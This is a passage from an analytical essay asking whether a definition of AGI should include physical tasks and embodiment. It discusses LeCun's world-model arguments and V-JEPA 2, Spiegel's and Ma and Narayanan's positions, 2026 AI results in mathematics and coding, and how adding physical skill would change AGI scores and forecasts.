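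The models are also old. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites later work in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's sensory and motor judgments. Such training teaches a model how people describe their experience without giving it the experience. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory information language already contains, and GPT-4's success suggests that it contains a lot.

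### LeCun's data comparison

LeCun approaches the question from machine learning rather than theories of the body. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years. In April 2026 he told an audience that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants AI systems to have a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. The system can then plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them.

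LeCun's best-known argument compares how much data text and vision provide. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports the version he gave at the RAISE Summit in Paris in 2026. He said that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision.

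The arithmetic is correct if one accepts the inputs. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun assumes that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which gives 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. The reading time is also about right for someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. But 2 megabytes a second is a rough estimate, and in 2024 LeCun used 20 megabytes a second and concluded that a child had seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models.

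A larger problem is that bytes do not measure how much there is to learn. At LeCun's rate, an hour of looking at a blank wall supplies 7.2 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 7,000 books. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but argues that the repetition is useful because it shows how objects behave. That is reasonable, but it makes the comparison with text depend on what the data contains, which byte totals do not show.

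Blind children are a harder case for LeCun's argument, since they become intelligent without any of the visual data. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Brodsky reports his answer that "for blind children, it's touch". He may be right that some rich sense is necessary, because no child grows up on text alone. But he gives no figure for touch, and if a child can become intelligent without 10^14 bytes of visual data, intelligence cannot require that quantity.

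LeCun has a large financial stake in this argument. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, and he is its executive chairman. But his views are older than the company. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before the same approach succeeded with text.

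### Predicting without pixels

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine exactly what will come into view, and a system that has to predict every pixel tends to produce a blurry average of the possible frames.

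LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of the missing part of its input. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun co-authored, applied it to video.

1. The software cuts a video clip into small blocks, each covering two frames and 16 by 16 pixels, and hides some of them.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which serve as the abstract description.
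3. A second network, the predictor, receives these numbers and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the numbers that describe each hidden block.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the target numbers.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the predictions and the targets.

An encoder E processes the visible part of the clip, x, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder, E′, processes the whole clip, y. A predictor P takes E(x) and the positions of the hidden blocks, m, and training minimizes |P(m, E(x)) − E′(y)| over those blocks.

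The encoder can reduce the error by describing what is predictable, such as the path of a moving ball, and leaving out what isn't, such as the position of each blade of grass. But if it gave every clip the same description, the predictions would always be perfect and the system would learn nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 updates the copy's settings using a running average of the encoder's, rather than adjusting them directly to reduce the error.

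### V-JEPA 2 on video and robots

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. With a small classifier added, the trained encoder correctly identified 77.3% of actions in a test that depends on recognizing motion. In a test of predicting what someone in a kitchen will do next, the model's top five predictions included the correct action 39.7% of the time, a 44% improvement on the previous best.

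The researchers then left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. This predictor predicts how a given movement will change the abstract description of the scene. To control an arm, the model receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The arm makes that movement and the process repeats.

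The researchers tested it in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
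| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings and V-JEPA 2 on about 23,000, so the result suggests that training on video greatly reduces the number of robot recordings needed. V-JEPA 2 also beat a model that plans by generating video, and it chose each movement in 16 seconds, compared with the other model's four minutes.

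But these tasks are simple, and the researchers helped the system. For picking and placing, they gave it pictures of two intermediate steps. They also tried different camera positions by hand until one worked. Prediction errors build up over longer plans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s, and that planning a vacation as a sequence of 800 million muscle movements would be hopeless. People plan at several levels of detail. LeCun agrees that machines will need to do the same, but V-JEPA 2 does not plan this way.

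A million hours of video is also more than 60 times what a four-year-old has been awake to see, yet V-JEPA 2 understands far less than a four-year-old. Children must therefore have something besides a lot of visual data, perhaps a better way of learning from it or the chance to act. LeCun describes babies repeatedly dropping toys from a highchair to see whether they fall. That example fits the developmental claim better than his own claim that observation is enough.

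### LeCun and Hassabis on "general" intelligence

LeCun calls for machines that understand the physical world, but he does not ask that AGI include physical tasks, because he rejects the term "AGI" and prefers "advanced machine intelligence". In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". On a podcast in December 2025, he called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" and argued that people only seem general to themselves. He said they are bad at chess, for example, because they cannot remember and search enough positions.

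Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

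LeCun and his colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that with real limits on time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They have a point, since even an ordinary laptop could compute almost anything with unlimited time and memory. But generality depends on how many things people can learn, so losing to a chess program does not show that they lack it.

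The two men disagree less about current technology. Both said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

### What language models have learned about the physical world

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought no language model would ever learn that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not know it. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, points out that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year later. LeCun's example was online by then, so it is a poor test by itself. But he had meant it to stand for a class of everyday facts, and language models now routinely answer questions about them.

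Training a language model to predict the next symbol can also produce something like a world model, an internal model of what its data describes. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. However, Othello is a closed game with exact rules, so the result may not extend to everyday physical settings such as a kitchen.

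Video tests have been harder for language models. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta showed an earlier version of V-JEPA pairs of clips, one of which showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They counted an answer as correct if the model's prediction error was larger for the impossible clip. V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on one test, while language models that accept video scored close to chance. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that LeCun told the RAISE Summit his models can flag impossible events, which is the ability Garrido's team tested.

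That advantage was not general. On a harder version of the test, also from Meta in 2025, most models performed at chance and people were almost always right. When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, the combined system scored 44.5% on a test that pairs nearly identical videos with the same question and gives credit only when both answers are right. Guessing would score 25%, and people score about 93%. All these scores are more than a year old, so they show that video understanding lagged behind language in 2025, but not that language models cannot catch up.

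The newest models also learn from images and video, so few leading systems are still trained on language alone, which makes LeCun's claim that language is not enough harder to test. He objects to the newer models too, because they convert images into tokens, the units in which they process text, and he thinks this loses most of what matters. That objection is about how best to learn from sensory data, which is a separate question from whether language is enough.

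## Should a definition of AGI include physical tasks?

Even if LeCun is right about how AI should learn, a definition of AGI could still leave out physical tasks. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, thinks such a definition is incomplete. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he writes that "a true AGI must be general across all domains", including problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food.

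### The case for including them

Spiegel argues that some physical problems cannot be reduced to manipulating symbols. Two people can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper, because the pieces only make the game easier to follow, but they cannot sweep a floor with pen and paper.

Spiegel also distrusts fluent language as evidence of other abilities. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know that fridges are larger than apples. A system that has never perceived either could reject it by learning a grammatical rule that allows apples to be in fridges but not the reverse. Given enough text, it could learn a vast number of such rules, and Spiegel conjectures that language models do something similar. If so, a good score on a written test is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person, and a physical test would be a useful check.

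Spiegel's phrase "originate in physical reality" is too broad. Infections and cracked bridges originate in physical reality, but doctors and engineers do much of their work on them at a desk. A mechanic can diagnose a fault over the phone. A cognitive-only definition mainly excludes carrying out the repair, so Spiegel needs a reason to think that carrying it out also takes intelligence.

*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) responds to the objection that moving around and controlling limbs is robotics, not AGI. It argues that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language too, leaving only abstract planning. AI researchers tried that for decades, but their abstractions left out much of what made the problems hard. For example, a planner cannot choose a feasible route through a building without knowing how much headroom its body needs and how much weight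 the floor will bear.

Hendrycks and colleagues include visual and auditory processing among their ten abilities. A good reply to them is that if interpreting an image belongs to the mind rather than the eye, then judging how hard to grip an egg arguably belongs to the mind too.

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) suspect that the usual boundary between intellectual and physical tasks reflects a cultural prejudice in favor of writing. An 1854 report that led to Britain's written civil service exams aimed to separate intellectual from "mechanical" labor. By that standard, someone who could describe a broken boiler in writing and order the parts was more intelligent than the person who mended it. Alan Turing drew a similar line in 1950, when he proposed testing machines through typed conversation. This history is a reason to distrust the boundary, but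 it does not show where a better one would go. Pothos and Widdows would judge a task by its complexity, whether it calls for a pen or a knife, and they say that a general notion of intelligence should not depend on one particular kind of body.

Tan and Jaiswal's main argument starts from the lack of an agreed test for AGI. Without one, AGI will in practice have arrived when enough respected researchers think it has. Superhuman chess did not convince them, and neither did language models that passed law exams. Good answers to written questions about common sense would convince some. But Tan and Jaiswal think most discerning researchers would not be convinced until a robot had coped for a long time with live, uncontrolled situations, as billions of people who could never pass a bar exam do every day.

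That prediction was reasonable in 2023, when language models still did badly on common sense. But weaker demonstrations failing to convince people doesn't mean that only a robot could convince them. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, have since committed to a standard that involves no robot.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, makes the boldest claim. It hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. It also suggests that embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. Its evidence is that every agent people agree is intelligent has a body, and that the complex behavior of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own.

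Every such agent is also made of living cells, so this evidence cannot show which shared feature matters. Fellous and colleagues also count a simulated body as a body if it senses its surroundings and acts on them. An agent in a physics simulator could therefore be embodied in their sense without handling a physical object. Their hypothesis supports giving AI something to act on, but not requiring it to pass a cooking test.

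### Software as an environment

*Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993), a reply to Brooks, questions whether an agent's environment needs to be physical. It argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for people who want to study complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, where a program can affect things people care about, for example by deleting the wrong file.

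Etzioni called his agents softbots, short for software robots. His group at the University of Washington was building one for the Unix operating system, which had led them to study how to plan with incomplete information and combine planning with acting. Softbots were cheaper than robots and avoided problems of perception and movement that he considered "thorny but peripheral". Brooks thought those problems were the core of intelligence, so calling them peripheral assumes what Etzioni needed to prove. But Etzioni judged the direction of research well, since the AI agents of 2026 mostly work with files, websites and code.

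Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, extend this into an argument about intelligence itself. (Shrikanth Narayanan is not the Arvind Narayanan who criticized Moravec's paradox.) They define grounding as a consistent connection between symbols and something outside those symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They extract four properties from five published definitions of intelligence and argue that the four together satisfy all five definitions.

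- Motivation means having goals, so that some situations count as better than others. Symbols alone do not rank anything, so motivation needs grounding. Living things have the goal of survival, but Ma and Narayanan regard this as just one long and difficult goal, and a digital environment could supply others.
- Prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text from statistical patterns.
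- Understanding causality requires acting and observing what changes. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it can be digital. A program can find out what a command does by running it.
- Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs have taught themselves chess and Go by trial and error.

They conclude that intelligence does not require a body but does require grounding, because prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. To illustrate, they imagine a language model that keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and tries to earn money online. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare the returns and expand whatever paid best. A human helper transfers money and passes websites' bot checks, but contributes no ideas.

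### Where the argument falls short

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends largely on how they define intelligence, and they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. One of their five definitions, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". If kitchens are among those environments, an agent that has all four properties only on the internet falls short of this definition.

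Ma and Narayanan answer that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent that exists only online does not need physical intuition. But this standard is too easy to meet to define general intelligence. A program that teaches itself Go has a goal, predicts how games will develop, learns what its moves lead to and improves with experience. It has mastered its environment, yet few people would call it AGI. Ma and Narayanan make a good case that something can be intelligent without a body, but they do not show how many environments a *general* intelligence has to cover, which is Spiegel's point.

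The human helper complicates the example too, because an agent that can direct someone through an identity check could direct the same person to replace a car's brake pads. If the repair counts as the agent's achievement, a system without a body can repair cars.

They also concede two points to the other side. They expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build, and they accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. The first point already looks like it concedes too much, because the most capable AI systems of 2026 are not robots. The second is more plausible, since robots still struggle with touch.

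### People who cannot move

One objection to a physical test is that people with severe paralysis would fail it. Stephen Hawking did much of his work in physics when he could barely move, and nobody would have said he lacked general intelligence because he could not make coffee.

Defenders of the developmental claim can reply that Hawking had learned through a body. He was 21 when doctors diagnosed his motor neuron disease, so he had spent two decades walking and handling things. His case counts against the definitional claim but hardly affects the developmental one.

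Spinal muscular atrophy can prevent a child from ever crawling or walking, yet children with the disease usually have normal intelligence. This suggests that moving around matters less to a child's mental development than one might expect from Held and Hein's experiment with kittens. But these children still see, hear, feel and make some movements, and people respond to them. Because every human has a body, human cases cannot settle whether a mind could develop without one.

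Supporters of a physical test could also ask whether an AI can learn to make an omelet after someone installs it in a suitable robot and gives it time to practice. This is a fairer test, since a paralyzed cook still knows how to make an omelet, but the results will be hard to interpret until robot hands are good enough that a failure is evidence about the software.

### Abstract work without a body

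Whether the lack of a body limits abstract thought is a factual question, and much better evidence became available in 2026 than earlier writers had. On November 24, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). One is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, a standard method of finding the best option under a set of constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

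The Hirsch result is especially relevant because an AI with no body settled a question in geometry about shapes that nobody can see or handle. People learn about shapes by seeing and handling objects, and Lakoff and Johnson would expect advanced geometry to build on that experience.

AI has also taken on longer software tasks. The evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In May 2026, METR put this at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, converted about 535,000 lines of code to the programming language Rust in 11 days.

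These results refute the strongest version of the developmental claim, that a system must learn through its own body before it can reason at a high level. They also make it hard to believe Spiegel's conjecture that language models only learn which words go together, because a new proof has to be correct as well as grammatical. A proof-checking program accepted the Hirsch proof, so it would be odd to call the result simulated mathematics.

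Defenders of embodiment still have two replies. The first, which defenders of Brooks can also make, is that the AI systems borrow their ideas from the people with bodies who wrote their training text. Success in mathematics cannot rule this out, but anyone who makes this reply accepts that a machine can use those ideas without having a body, which is what matters for building AGI.

The other reply draws on Pothos and Widdows, who list embodiment among the ingredients of humanity's greatest achievements, such as complex scientific theories. They argue that bodies create needs, and that chatbots have no needs and therefore no curiosity. People had posed both of the problems that AI solved in November, so an AI that chose its own questions and developed something comparable to quantum mechanics would be stronger evidence against Pothos and Widdows.

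### Adding an eleventh ability

If Hendrycks and colleagues added physical skill to their ten abilities, weighted all eleven equally, and gave every model zero for the new one, each model's total score would fall to ten-elevenths of its old value.

| Model | Ten abilities | Eleven abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 52% |
| A model with full marks on the original ten | 100% | 91% |

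Adding physical skill to the ten abilities would change a model's score only a little, but it could change whether the model counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at 100%, so a model with full marks on the original ten would no longer qualify unless it also had full marks for physical skill. Khoja's forecasts for 2028 and 2030 were for a score of 95%. To reach that on the eleven-ability scale, a model with full marks on the original ten would need at least 45% for physical skill, so his dates would depend on robotics.

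If physical skill were added as an eleventh ability, a rule that requires at least some competence in every ability would also exclude any model with no physical skill from counting as AGI. GPT-5 fails that rule even without the eleventh ability, because it scores zero for long-term memory storage.

The result also depends on how finely one divides physical skill. Adding the four sensory and motor abilities in CHC theory that Hendrycks and colleagues left out, each scored at zero, would reduce GPT-5 to 41% and the model with full marks to 71%. If physical work counted for half of the total, that model would score 50%. No experiment can show which weighting is correct.

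### Forecasts with and without robots

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has one question about when "weakly general" AI will arrive, which does not require robotics, and another about "general" AI, which does. In 2026 the median forecast for weakly general AI was September 3, 2027, with a range of September 2026 to November 2029. The median for general AI was a little over three years later, on November 8, 2030, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036.

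Robotics accounts for only part of the gap. The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to assemble a model car, pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who ask difficult questions, and meet standards for expert knowledge and programming. In late October 2025 the median was June 2033, so forecasters moved it forward by more than two and a half years within about a year.

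Stricter requirements for non-physical work can push back the forecast date of AGI much more than requiring a robot does. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts using a definition that excludes physical work. To qualify, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for when was 2050.

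This is about 20 years later than the Metaculus date for an AI that can also build a model car. Different people answered the two questions, and the experts answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. But doing nearly every office job better than most professionals is also much harder than assembling a model car. A difference between AGI forecasts may therefore reflect how demanding the whole definitions are, rather than whether they include robotics.

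### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Spiegel and Hendrycks could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. The dispute over whether intelligence needs a body is also partly about definitions. Fellous and colleagues count a body in a simulator as embodiment, while Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as being present in the physical world.

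Whether a definition of AGI should include physical tasks depends on what the definition is for. An official planning for a shortage of care workers needs to know when machines will be able to lift and wash people, and a forecast based on a cognitive-only definition could be years too early. Someone preparing for AI-run cyberattacks has the opposite problem, because a forecast based on a definition that requires robotics could be too late.

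Other disagreements are about facts. One is whether a system that has never had a body will reach a limit in abstract thought. The results of 2026 show that any such limit must be very high. Another is whether training mostly on text and video can prepare a robot for an unfamiliar kitchen. Whether a system's general intelligence is simulated or actual is not yet a factual question, because Fellous and colleagues do not name a task that only actual general intelligence could do.
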